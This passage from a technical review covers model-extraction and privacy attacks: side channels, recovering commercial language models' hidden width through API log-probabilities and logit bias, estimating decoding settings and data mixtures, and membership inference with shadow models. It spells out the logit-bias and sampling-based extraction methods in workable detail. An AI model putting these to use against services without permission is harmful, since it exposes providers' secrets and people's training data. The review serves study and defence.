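The cache attack requires the attacker's program to run on the same chip as the target. Yan and colleagues consider this feasible because cloud platforms let customers upload their own code and place several customers on one machine. They chose CPUs because large providers widely used them for predictions at the time. Models that need one or more whole GPUs leave less room for another customer's program, so the attack is better suited to small models on shared machines than to the largest models.

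For attacks that require physical access, devices such as cameras, phones and cars are easier targets than data centres. An attacker can buy one of these devices, take it apart and measure it for as long as they like. This removes much of the practical difficulty, including the noise, since the attacker can repeat each measurement. Hu and colleagues point out that what the attacker learns then applies to every other device with the same model. *Leaking at the Edge*, in which Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recover a model's inputs from the emissions of an Edge TPU, also distinguishes between such devices and data centres.

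All the reconstruction methods depend on some knowledge of the software. Yan and colleagues need the library's block size, Hu and colleagues train their translator on the same software and hardware as the target, and Kurian and colleagues need a device on which to run their comparisons. This requirement is modest because most developers use a handful of public libraries. Yan and colleagues worked out the block sizes of MKL, whose code is secret, by running it on matrices of increasing size and noting when the number of blocks changed.

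### Watching a model run or watching it train

None of the attacks above recovers the learning rate, the optimiser or λ. Two networks with the same architecture carry out the same operations in the same order, whichever optimiser produced their weights. These attacks cannot detect dropout either, because all units are active once training ends. The metamodel, by contrast, could usually detect it from a digit network's outputs.

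When a server processes several inputs together, an observer can often tell how many, because each input adds a row to the input matrix or another round of multiplications. This inference batch size is easy to mistake for the batch size used in training, but the two need not be related.

Papers use the word "hyperparameter" inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack recovers a model's architecture or its training settings. Kurian and colleagues describe their method as exhaustive hyperparameter extraction, but every setting they extract is an architecture hyperparameter. Hu and colleagues use "hyper-parameters" only for training settings such as the learning rate and momentum, and they do not recover any.

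An attacker who obtains the weights could try to infer hyperparameters from them indirectly, by predicting the optimiser with the classifiers of Eilertsen and colleagues, or by calculating λ if they also have the training data. Weights recovered from emissions are only approximate, though, so errors would add up across the two steps.

Observing training should reveal more. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs only the current weights and gradients, whereas Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight. In the digit network, that means reading and writing 159,020 extra numbers at each update, which could show up in the memory traffic. The batch size would appear in the matrix dimensions, and counting the updates would give the length of training. The learning rate is harder to recover because multiplying by 0.1 takes as long as multiplying by 0.01. λ is hard to recover for the same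 reason, although an observer might notice whether the software applies a penalty at all. Emissions that vary with the numbers being processed might reveal both values, but that would mean extending the microcontroller attack to the much more complex chips used for training.

The 2020 paper *Leaky DNN* studied an attacker who shares a GPU with someone training a model. The GPU switches between the two users' programs, and the delays in the attacker's program depend on what the other program is doing. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels, presents the attack as a way to infer a model's architecture, including the types and order of its layers. The attack is therefore evidence that training leaks the architecture, but it does not establish that an attacker can recover the learning rate.

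An attacker also has fewer chances to observe training. A deployed model repeats its computation with every request, often on a device the attacker can own, while a training run may happen only once, on machines the model's owner controls. Training is more exposed when a customer rents part of a shared GPU to fine-tune a small model, because a stranger's program may be running on the same chip.

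## What can be recovered from a language model behind an API?

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive an answer, without access to the weights or the hardware. In early 2024, two research groups showed that API access can be enough to measure a commercial language model's hidden width, an architecture hyperparameter. Other researchers have used a service's answers to estimate decoding settings such as the temperature. There is much less evidence on whether training settings can be recovered.

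### Why output scores reveal the width

After a language model processes a prompt, it holds the result as a list of d numbers, the hidden state **h**. The hidden width is d. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. The first LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each score vector therefore has 32,000 entries, but only a few thousand numbers determine them all.

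A model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows the effect. Let the rows of **W** be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts that produce the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3) then give these scores:

| Hidden state | Score vector |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The third score vector is twice the first plus three times the second. The score vector for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two, so the rank of the collection (the largest number of vectors that can be chosen from it so that none is a combination of the others) stays at 2, the hidden width. The attacker can find this width from the score vectors alone, without seeing **W** or **h**.

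Real score vectors never combine exactly because of rounding errors. To estimate the model's width, the attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the vectors vary in each of several independent directions, and looks for the point where the values drop sharply. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The estimate was within one of the true width for five of them, including 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision the model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions. The method measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be smaller than the width its designer chose.

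### Getting scores out of an API

Commercial services return log-probabilities instead of scores. A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant that is the same for every token but changes from prompt to prompt. For the first prompt above, the constant is 2.21 and the log-probabilities are −1.21, −2.21, −1.21 and −1.21. This constant can raise the rank by one. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) removes it by subtracting each vector's average from its entries, which gives (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) whether the attacker starts from scores or log-probabilities.

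Services also returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. In early 2024, however, OpenAI's API returned the top five and accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer could add to the score of chosen tokens. The attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that was most likely without any bias. If y stands for the returned log-probabilities, the original scores satisfy

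$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

For example, if the attacker adds a bias of 10 to token i and the API returns −1 for i and −3 for token R, then i originally scored 8 less than R. Each query reveals four scores relative to R, and the attacker repeats the process with other tokens.

To find the width d, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than d tokens on each of slightly more than d prompts, not for the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, that is at least 2,048 × 2,048 scores, or about a million queries if each query yields four scores.

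### Widths recovered from OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
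| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, which makes this the best-verified recovery of a hyperparameter from commercial language models. At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the two gpt-3.5 widths. They extracted the last layer only for ada and babbage, and they could determine it only up to an unknown change of coordinates, because matching rotations of **W** and **h** leave every score the same.

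The scores also revealed a second architecture hyperparameter, the normalisation method. Many language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the hidden state's mean, while another, RMSNorm, doesn't. If the attacker subtracts the average of all the score vectors from each one, the rank falls by one for LayerNorm and stays the same for RMSNorm. The rank fell for ada and babbage, as expected of models based on GPT-2's design.

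Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the width of another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They collected nearly 6,000 output vectors in February 2024 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate and designers usually choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, since the width of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is a multiple of 512 but not a power of two, and the measured range includes another multiple of 512, 4,608. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, so "at most about 4,650" is safer than 4,096.

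### What the width leaves open

A model's width is a clue to its size. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. But a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have many more parameters at the same width.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested recovery on toy models with a width of 64. The width was still recoverable after Khilar added random noise about as large as the scores, but the error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise. The rest of the architecture is harder to determine from the scores, because different designs deeper in the network can give identical outputs. When Khilar added two units with cancelling effects to an inner layer of 32 units, no output changed, so no number of queries could reveal the addition. A trained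 model is unlikely to contain such an exact pair, but the example shows that outputs alone do not determine the architecture.

Finlayson and colleagues also propose using the score vectors to detect changes to a model. Vectors from a different model, or from the same model after full fine-tuning, lie in a different d-dimensional space. A customer who compares vectors from two dates could therefore notice that the provider had retrained the last layer. If the scores change but the space does not, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only other layers. In either case, the customer would learn something about what the provider did, but not which learning rate or batch size it used.

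### With one log-probability per answer

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API in June 2025 as still offering both a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. With these, an attacker can find any token's score by raising its bias until the model picks it, though this takes several queries per token. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues report in July 2026 that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model chose and no longer accept a bias. Some providers may be exceptions, so an attacker would have to check each service.

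Ellis and colleagues tested whether the width is still recoverable under the stricter rules. Their attack, NightVision, sends the same prompt many times at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Each answer reveals one token's log-probability. The attacker repeats this for many prompts and keeps only the tokens that appeared under all of them. Each prompt then has a value for every remaining token, and the attacker can estimate the rank as before. Strings of unusual characters work best as prompts because what follows them is hard to predict, so the model's answers vary widely.

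Collecting enough of these common tokens takes many answers. Ellis and colleagues prove a bound for the ideal case in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a width of 4,096 and 4,096 prompts, the bound is about 720,000 answers per prompt, or nearly 3 billion in all. In practice, they needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000, compared with the $200 to $800 that Carlini and colleagues paid for the gpt-3.5 models.

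The results are also much less precise. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by an average of 23 per cent. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. Ellis and colleagues then combined the estimated width with the time the model took to produce its first token, which increases with the number of layers. From these they estimated the numbers of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53 per cent for models with at least 3 billion parameters. With an error of that size, the estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model would be 33 or 107 billion. As with other side channels, traffic from other customers could increase the error.

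NightVision therefore shows that restricting the API hasn't completely removed the leak, but an attacker who spends $200,000 would get only a rough idea of the model's size. According to Ellis and colleagues, a 2026 method by Li also estimates the number of parameters, but from text alone. It uses the model's answers to obscure factual questions, since larger models tend to memorise more facts.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

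Many companies build products on someone else's language model and choose how the product turns the model's probabilities into text. Besides setting the temperature, they may use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, or top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. An attacker can estimate the temperature, k and p by sending one prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears.

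Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, compare those counts with the model's own probabilities. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the model's probabilities for two tokens at a temperature of 1, and let p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ be the shares of answers that contain them. The temperature is

$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i / p_j)}{\ln(p'_i / p'_j)}$$

In the first section's example of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the first token is 2.72 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1. If the first token appears 7.39 times as often as the second in the answers, the natural logarithms of the two ratios are 1 and 2, and dividing the first by the second gives a temperature of 0.5. Top-k or top-p sampling doesn't affect the calculation as long as both tokens remain available, because the software rescales their probabilities by the same factor.

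An attacker can estimate p from the rescaling. At a temperature of 1, the three tokens have probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. With p = 0.9, the software keeps the first two, which add up to 91 per cent, and rescales them to 73.1 and 26.9 per cent. Dividing 66.5 by 73.1 gives an estimate of 0.91. Any p from just above 0.665 up to 0.91 would have kept the same two tokens, so the attacker has to try other prompts to narrow the range. Other prompts also distinguish top-p from top-k, because the software always keeps two tokens with k = 2, but the number varies with p = 0.9.

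Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on their own installations of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and through the GPT-3 API, with decoding settings they had chosen themselves. With 10,000 queries, the estimated temperature was usually within about 0.01 of the true value. Finding k took 700 queries for k = 30 and 8,000 for k = 100, because the least likely permitted token has to appear at least once. The estimates were worse when a system used top-k and top-p together. When the true values were k = 40 and p = 0.8, the estimates were 35 and 0.83. The attacks on four versions of GPT-3 cost between $0.80 and $40.

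By comparison, Naseh and colleagues estimate that a company would pay $63,000 to have 20 people rate 100 paragraphs for each of nine configurations in order to choose good settings. That assumes an unusually thorough evaluation. Copying the settings would help a competitor only if it served the same or a very similar model, since a good temperature for one model may be poor for another.

The attacker needs the model's original probabilities as well as its answers, and some services supply these probabilities. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's API and the serving software vLLM typically report log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature they use to choose the token. If a product hides the probabilities but runs an open model, the attacker can calculate them with a copy of that model.

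*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that relies less on the probabilities. It uses prompts with many roughly equally likely answers, such as a request for random nouns, and estimates k by counting the different answers returned. In tests on four open models with k between 1 and 500, the estimate was within five of the true value for 71 to 81 per cent of systems, depending on the model. Estimating p still required knowing roughly how likely each answer was.

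Ippolito and colleagues also tried the method on one live product, ChatGPT, around the start of 2023. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Four different prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81, but the researchers could not check this figure. A low temperature, or training that left ChatGPT with a strong preference for certain numbers, could produce the same pattern. The ChatGPT estimate is therefore only suggestive, unlike the convincing results from tests where the researchers controlled the settings.

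A newer approach may not require repeated queries. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) uses a separate language model to score an existing text, then finds the temperature that best fits its tokens. The estimate depends on the scoring model.

Temperature, top-k and top-p control how a trained model samples text, so they contain no information about the learning rate, batch size or optimiser used to train it. An attacker who recovers them learns more about how the product generates text, but not how to train a more faithful shadow model.

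### Learning rate, batch size and data mixture

A search in October 2026 of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found none that recovered the learning rate or batch size of a commercial language model. The search covered only preprints, and a company or criminal group that had recovered either setting might not disclose it. Still, the lack of results is unsurprising because, unlike the width, neither setting leaves a simple trace in the scores, and the metamodels described earlier are impractical for models this large.

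Researchers have made more progress on the data mixture, the shares of training text that come from sources such as web pages, books and code. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from text that the model writes in response to neutral prompts. A classifier sorts this text into categories, and the attacker then corrects for the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the only categories are code and research papers, and the classifier labels 90 per cent of code correctly but mislabels 20 per cent of papers as code. If it labels 34 per cent of the model's output as code, the true share of code, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34, so π is 20 per cent.

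Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models whose developers had published the mixture. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true shares, so a score of 90 per cent means that 10 per cent of the total was in the wrong category. Scores were 79 to 95 per cent with six broad categories, 62 to 66 per cent with 17 categories, and 30 per cent for a coding model trained on 87 programming languages. The attacker has to know the right categories in advance, which is harder when the training data are secret. Commercial chat models have also had further training that changes what they write, and neutral prompts may not remove this distortion.

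A model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, also holds information about the text used to build it. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the list of tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order of these merges to estimate what the sample contained. Suppose "th" makes up 3 per cent of pairs in English text and 1 per cent in code, while "()" makes up 2 per cent in code and none in English. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "()", code made up less than 75 per cent of the sample. Thousands of such comparisons can narrow the range. The paper estimates that Llama 3's developers extended the GPT-3.5 tokenizer with 48 per cent non-English text and 30 per cent code.

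This method works on a company's real tokenizer, so it comes closer than *LLMSurgeon* to recovering a commercial secret. But it recovers the mixture of text used to build the tokenizer, and a developer can train the model on a different mixture. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) presents such methods only as an indirect way to get a rough idea of a closed model's data.

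## Does knowing the training settings improve membership inference?

Stolen training settings are most likely to be useful in membership inference, because the strongest attacks train shadow models and the attacker has to choose settings for them. Experiments show that well-chosen settings strengthen these attacks. However, by training a few hundred more models, an attacker can often find settings that work nearly as well as the target model's real settings.

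### The likelihood ratio attack

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the simple threshold attack, which flags records with a low error as members, on a network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, only 48 per cent were members. A low error often means only that an image is easy to classify. For example, a clear photograph of a ship gets a low error whether or not the model trained on it.

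Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, allows for this by comparing the target's answer on a record with the answers of shadow models on the same record:

1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. Note the confidence p that each shadow model assigns to the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
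3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the rest.
4. Calculate the target's score s on the record and compare how likely it is under each distribution.

The conversion spreads out confidences that would otherwise bunch up near 1. Confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become scores of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The comparison in the last step is a ratio of two densities:

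$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose that for one photograph the two score distributions have means of 6 for models trained on it and 3 for models not trained on it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives a score of 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.6 per cent. This score is 0.5 from the first mean and 2.5 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is e^((2.5² − 0.5²)/2), or about 20. The attacker flags the photograph as a member if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more members.

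Each record appears in half of the subsets, so the attacker can use the same shadow models to test every record. With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 8.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original shadow-model attack, which found 0.3 per cent in the same test. A variant of LiRA uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them before knowing which records to test. This variant found 7.1 per cent.

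### Where the settings enter

Everything in the ratio except the target's score comes from the shadow models. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore defines LiRA with shadow models that share the target's architecture and training algorithm. If either differs, the two score distributions estimated from the shadow models may be shifted from the target's.

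Suppose the attacker in the example above uses too low a learning rate, so the shadow models are less confident and the two means are 4.5 and 1.5 instead of 6 and 3. A target that never trained on the photograph might give it a score of 4, which is one standard deviation above the true mean for non-members. The right shadow models would produce a ratio of 0.22, which is evidence against membership, but the wrong ones produce a ratio of about 20, the same as for the member above.

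Raising the threshold can correct only part of this error, because no single threshold works for every photograph. The shift of 1.5 adds 4.5 to the logarithm of the ratio for this photograph, because the two means are 3 apart, but it would add only 1.5 for a photograph whose means are 1 apart.

The attacker also has to discover that the threshold needs raising. Researchers usually measure the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, and they set the threshold using knowledge of which records the target model was trained on. Their results for mismatched settings therefore measure how well the attack still ranks records, but not the errors caused by a badly placed threshold.

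### What a wrong guess costs

Early evidence suggested that knowing the training settings made little difference. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported comparable attack performance when the shadow model's architecture and parameters differed from the target's. The attack trains a single shadow model and then a classifier that separates members from non-members by their three highest class probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, 95 per cent of the records it flagged were members, and it found 95 per cent of all members.

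That result doesn't apply to LiRA. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it implies an FPR of about 5 per cent, fifty times the rate at which Carlini and colleagues compared attacks. The target model was also only 22 per cent accurate. Salem and colleagues even trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack the CIFAR-100 image classifier, with almost no loss of performance. An attack that works across such different data must rely on a very general tendency of overfitted models to be much more confident on their training records. Almost any shadow model will show this tendency, whatever its settings.

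Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA itself with mismatched shadow models, at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. They varied three things:

- **Architecture:** the attack worked best with the target's own architecture, but a similar one made little difference. Against a publicly available ResNet-34, the TPR fell from 5 to 4 per cent when the shadow models were ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 networks.
- **Optimiser:** the choice between plain stochastic gradient descent, the same with momentum, and Adam had minimal effect.
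- **Data augmentation:** this mattered most. The attacker uses the guessed augmentation both to train the shadow models and to make extra queries with altered copies of each image, so a wrong guess does harm twice.

These tests did not vary the learning rate, batch size or λ. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) changed all three, along with the length of training. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. Its owner trained it for 400 epochs with a batch size of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The attacker trained 256 shadow models for 100 epochs with a batch size of 200, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.01 per cent, and includes the paper's own attack, ImpMIA, which uses the target's weights and no shadow models.

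| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that LiRA assumes | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Candidate records all from the target's distribution | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of candidates that are members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA kept 77 per cent of its TPR when four settings were wrong at once. An attacker who made this guess and then stole the real settings would therefore find 31 per cent more members. This gain is smaller than the gain from having candidate records that match the target's data. The result covers only one wrong guess on one dataset, and it does not show which settings mattered because all four changed together.

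### Choosing settings by the target's outputs

An attacker who doesn't know the target model's training settings doesn't have to guess them blindly. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing settings for LiRA's shadow models in this case. Both assume that the attacker has similar data and can query the target.

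In the first, ACC-LiRA, the attacker tries several settings on each shadow dataset and trains a shadow model with those that give the best accuracy on held-out records. The target model's owner presumably chose its settings in much the same way. But two equally accurate models can give very different scores to the same record, and LiRA depends on those scores.

The second, KL-LiRA, looks for shadow models whose scores resemble the target's:

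1. Run the accuracy search on a few shadow datasets to get a list of candidate settings.
2. Train one or more models with each candidate.
3. Put the same records through these models and the target, and fit a normal distribution to each model's scores.
4. Choose the candidate whose distribution is closest to the target's, and train all the shadow models with it.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For a target with mean μ_T and variance σ_T², and a shadow model with mean μ_S and variance σ_S², it is

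$$\phi_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\mu_S - \mu_T)^2}{\sigma_S^2} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2} - \ln\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2} - 1\right]$$

In one example, the target's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Candidate A gives a mean of 5.5 and the same standard deviation, so the divergence is ½[0.25/4 + 1 − 0 − 1], or 0.03. Candidate B gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the divergence is ½[9/2.25 + 4/2.25 − ln(4/2.25) − 1], or 2.10. The attacker chooses A because its divergence is smaller, even though B's models are more confident in the correct labels. Shadow models trained with B would give even non-members high scores, so the target's scores for members would no longer look unusually high by comparison.

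The published procedure scores each candidate model on its own training records, but the target trained on only some of those records. A model with exactly the target's settings would therefore tend to score higher than the target. The same bias affects every candidate, so the best one may still rank first, but the method could favour settings that overfit less than the target's.

### How well the matching works

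Pradhan and colleagues ran their main experiments on transfer learning, in which the owner adapts a large pretrained model to a small dataset. They adapted a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using 50 or 100 images per category and training either the last layer alone or the last layer and a few small additions. The attacker knew the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs (40), so only the batch size and learning rate were secret.

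The number of models the attacker must train with KL-LiRA is

$$C \times T + C \times (N - 1) + M - N$$

where C is the number of candidates, T the number of trials in each search, N the number of models per candidate and M the number of shadow models. In a test on CIFAR-100, 16 candidates with one model each were enough to match a much larger search. With 20 trials and 128 shadow models, that gives 320 + 0 + 127 = 447. ACC-LiRA needs a search for each of the 128 shadow models.

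| Attack | Settings known | Models to train | Average TPR at 0.1% FPR, relative to LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | yes | 128 | 100% |
| KL-LiRA | no | 447 | nearly 100% |
| ACC-LiRA | no | 2,560 | 25% |

Results varied around this average. Against the ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10, for instance, KL-LiRA reached 88 per cent of LiRA's TPR. It also matched LiRA at low false positive rates against small digit classifiers trained from scratch, which suggests that the result is not limited to transfer learning.

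ACC-LiRA did much worse despite using almost six times as many models. Pradhan and colleagues found that its score distributions for members and non-members were wide and overlapped heavily. They suspect this is because every shadow model had different settings, which adds variation unrelated to membership.

The 25 per cent figure may overstate how much an attacker loses by not knowing the settings. ACC-LiRA differs from KL-LiRA in choosing settings for accuracy and in using different settings for each shadow model. An attacker could avoid this variation by using one ordinary configuration throughout, but the experiments did not test this. The shadow models in Golbari and colleagues' test did share one configuration, and LiRA kept 77 per cent of its TPR even though the settings were far from correct. The models and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but using the same settings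 for every shadow model may matter as much as guessing them accurately.

Even ACC-LiRA did better at low false positive rates than three attacks that train no shadow models, including a simple version of Salem and colleagues' attack. An attacker unsure of the settings would therefore still gain from training shadow models.

### Unknown architectures and longer lists of settings

KL-LiRA did not make up for a wrong architecture. When the shadow models and the target had different architectures, both KL-LiRA and ACC-LiRA lost about 93 per cent of their TPR at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. KL-LiRA's TPR was still 75 per cent higher than ACC-LiRA's on average, but both were very low.

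This loss is far larger than the drop from 5 to 4 per cent that Carlini and colleagues found. The mismatched networks in their test belonged to the same family and were all trained from scratch on the same images. In transfer learning, the architecture comes with pretrained weights, and when the owner trains only the last layer, those weights almost entirely determine how the model represents an image. The images that are easy for a convolutional network may be quite different from those that are easy for a vision transformer, so the shadow models' scores for an image are of little use in predicting the target's.

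Identifying the pretrained model would therefore probably help this attacker more than stealing the learning rate. It may also be easier, because metamodels and hardware side channels can both recognise well-known architectures, and owners often start from one of a few popular public models. An attacker might also add several architectures to KL-LiRA's list of candidates and choose among them using the same measure, although Pradhan and colleagues did not test this.

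The attack also weakened when more training settings were secret. When the number of epochs could be anything from 1 to 200, KL-LiRA's TPR fell, apparently to 62 per cent of its value with the number fixed (the paper's phrase, "0.62× lower", is ambiguous). The gap between KL-LiRA and LiRA with the true settings also widened. Each extra secret setting gives the search more combinations to cover, and a real owner might also have chosen the optimiser, weight decay, augmentation and a schedule for lowering the learning rate.

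### Does secrecy protect the members?

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that keeping the hyperparameters secret gives no extra privacy to a model trained without DP. (DP weakens all three versions of LiRA, as a later section explains.) Their results support this conclusion for an attacker who knows the architecture and has only two settings to find. The conclusion is too strong in general, because the attack was weaker when the length of training was also secret, and because secrecy makes more work for the attacker.

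In the example above, the attacker trains 319 extra models. This would take about 32 hours at the six minutes per model that Carlini and colleagues report for training CIFAR networks from scratch. If each model took a day to train, it would take most of a year on one machine. Pradhan and colleagues warn that an efficient attack may need at least 1,000 models if LiRA alone needs 256. Their formula gives 575 with 16 candidates, so they may have had a more thorough search in mind.

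Stolen training settings save an attacker money more than they help find members. The attacker could spend the savings on more shadow models, but would gain little. Carlini and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond 64 shadow models, and LiRA's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.4 per cent with both 256 and 1,024 shadow models.

Whether knowing the training settings saves an attacker money depends on how the attacker gets them. A metamodel like the one Oh and colleagues built needs thousands of trained networks, many more than 319, so it would cost more than it saves unless the attacker had many targets. Reading the settings in a paper or a configuration file costs nothing, so publishing them makes the attack cheaper.

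Wang and Gong's formula for λ is not useful as a first step in membership inference, because it requires the exact training records, and anyone who has those already knows the members. A larger collection that contains the training records would not work either, because every record the model had not trained on would distort the estimate.

An attacker may be able to match the settings more easily when the owner used a cloud service that chooses them automatically. Salem and colleagues point out that Shokri and colleagues made their shadow models resemble the target by training them with the same service. The attacker then gets similar settings without learning what they are.

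KL-LiRA is a kind of hyperparameter stealing attack. The learning rates it selected were close to the targets' real ones, while those ACC-LiRA selected were not clearly related to them. Few other attacks recover a learning rate from a model's answers. For membership inference, though, the attacker only needs settings that produce similar scores, even if they differ from the owner's.

An owner's choice of training settings probably affects members' privacy more than keeping those settings secret does. Carlini and colleagues found that models trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that combining measures against overfitting, such as more augmentation, dropout and weight decay, made LiRA significantly weaker. Adding transfer learning weakened it further. Their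 attacker could train 256 shadow models and approximate the target's architecture and settings, so the protection did not depend on secrecy. The models also became more accurate.

### Using the weights instead of shadow models

An attacker who can download the target's weights may not need to know how the owner trained it. ImpMIA relies on the equation behind Buzaglo and colleagues' data reconstruction method, which writes the weights **w** as a combination of the training records' gradients. If the network classifies all its training records correctly and training continues for long enough, the weights approach this form (up to a scaling factor):

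$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_i c_i \, \mathbf{g}_i$$

Here **g**ᵢ is the gradient of record i's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and cᵢ is a nonnegative multiplier. ImpMIA starts with a pool of candidate records and solves only for the multipliers. Records that the network did not train on should get multipliers near zero.

Suppose a network has three weights, (3, 1, 2), and the attacker has three candidate records, with gradients (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The gradients add up to the weights only if they are multiplied by 2, 0 and 1 respectively. The first and third records are therefore probably members, but there is no evidence that the second is. In practice there are millions of weights and many thousands of candidates, and the equation holds only approximately, so the attack solves it separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights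 and combines the results.

This calculation does not use the learning rate, batch size or optimiser, and the multipliers absorb λ, so ImpMIA's TPR in the table above did not change when the training settings were unknown. But LiRA with the wrong settings still found more members, 5.81 per cent against ImpMIA's 3.67 per cent. ImpMIA found more only when the attacker also lacked matching data and did not know what share of the candidates were members.

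Golbari and colleagues describe the combined case as the realistic one, and it may be for many released models. However, ImpMIA works best when the pool contains the whole training set, which is a demanding requirement. On CIFAR-10, when the pool contained only a tenth of the training records, ImpMIA found 0.94 per cent of the members without any false positives, while LiRA found 1.20 per cent. ImpMIA is therefore more suitable for someone checking whether a developer trained on a particular public collection than for an outsider who has a few patients' records and wants to know whether a hospital used them.

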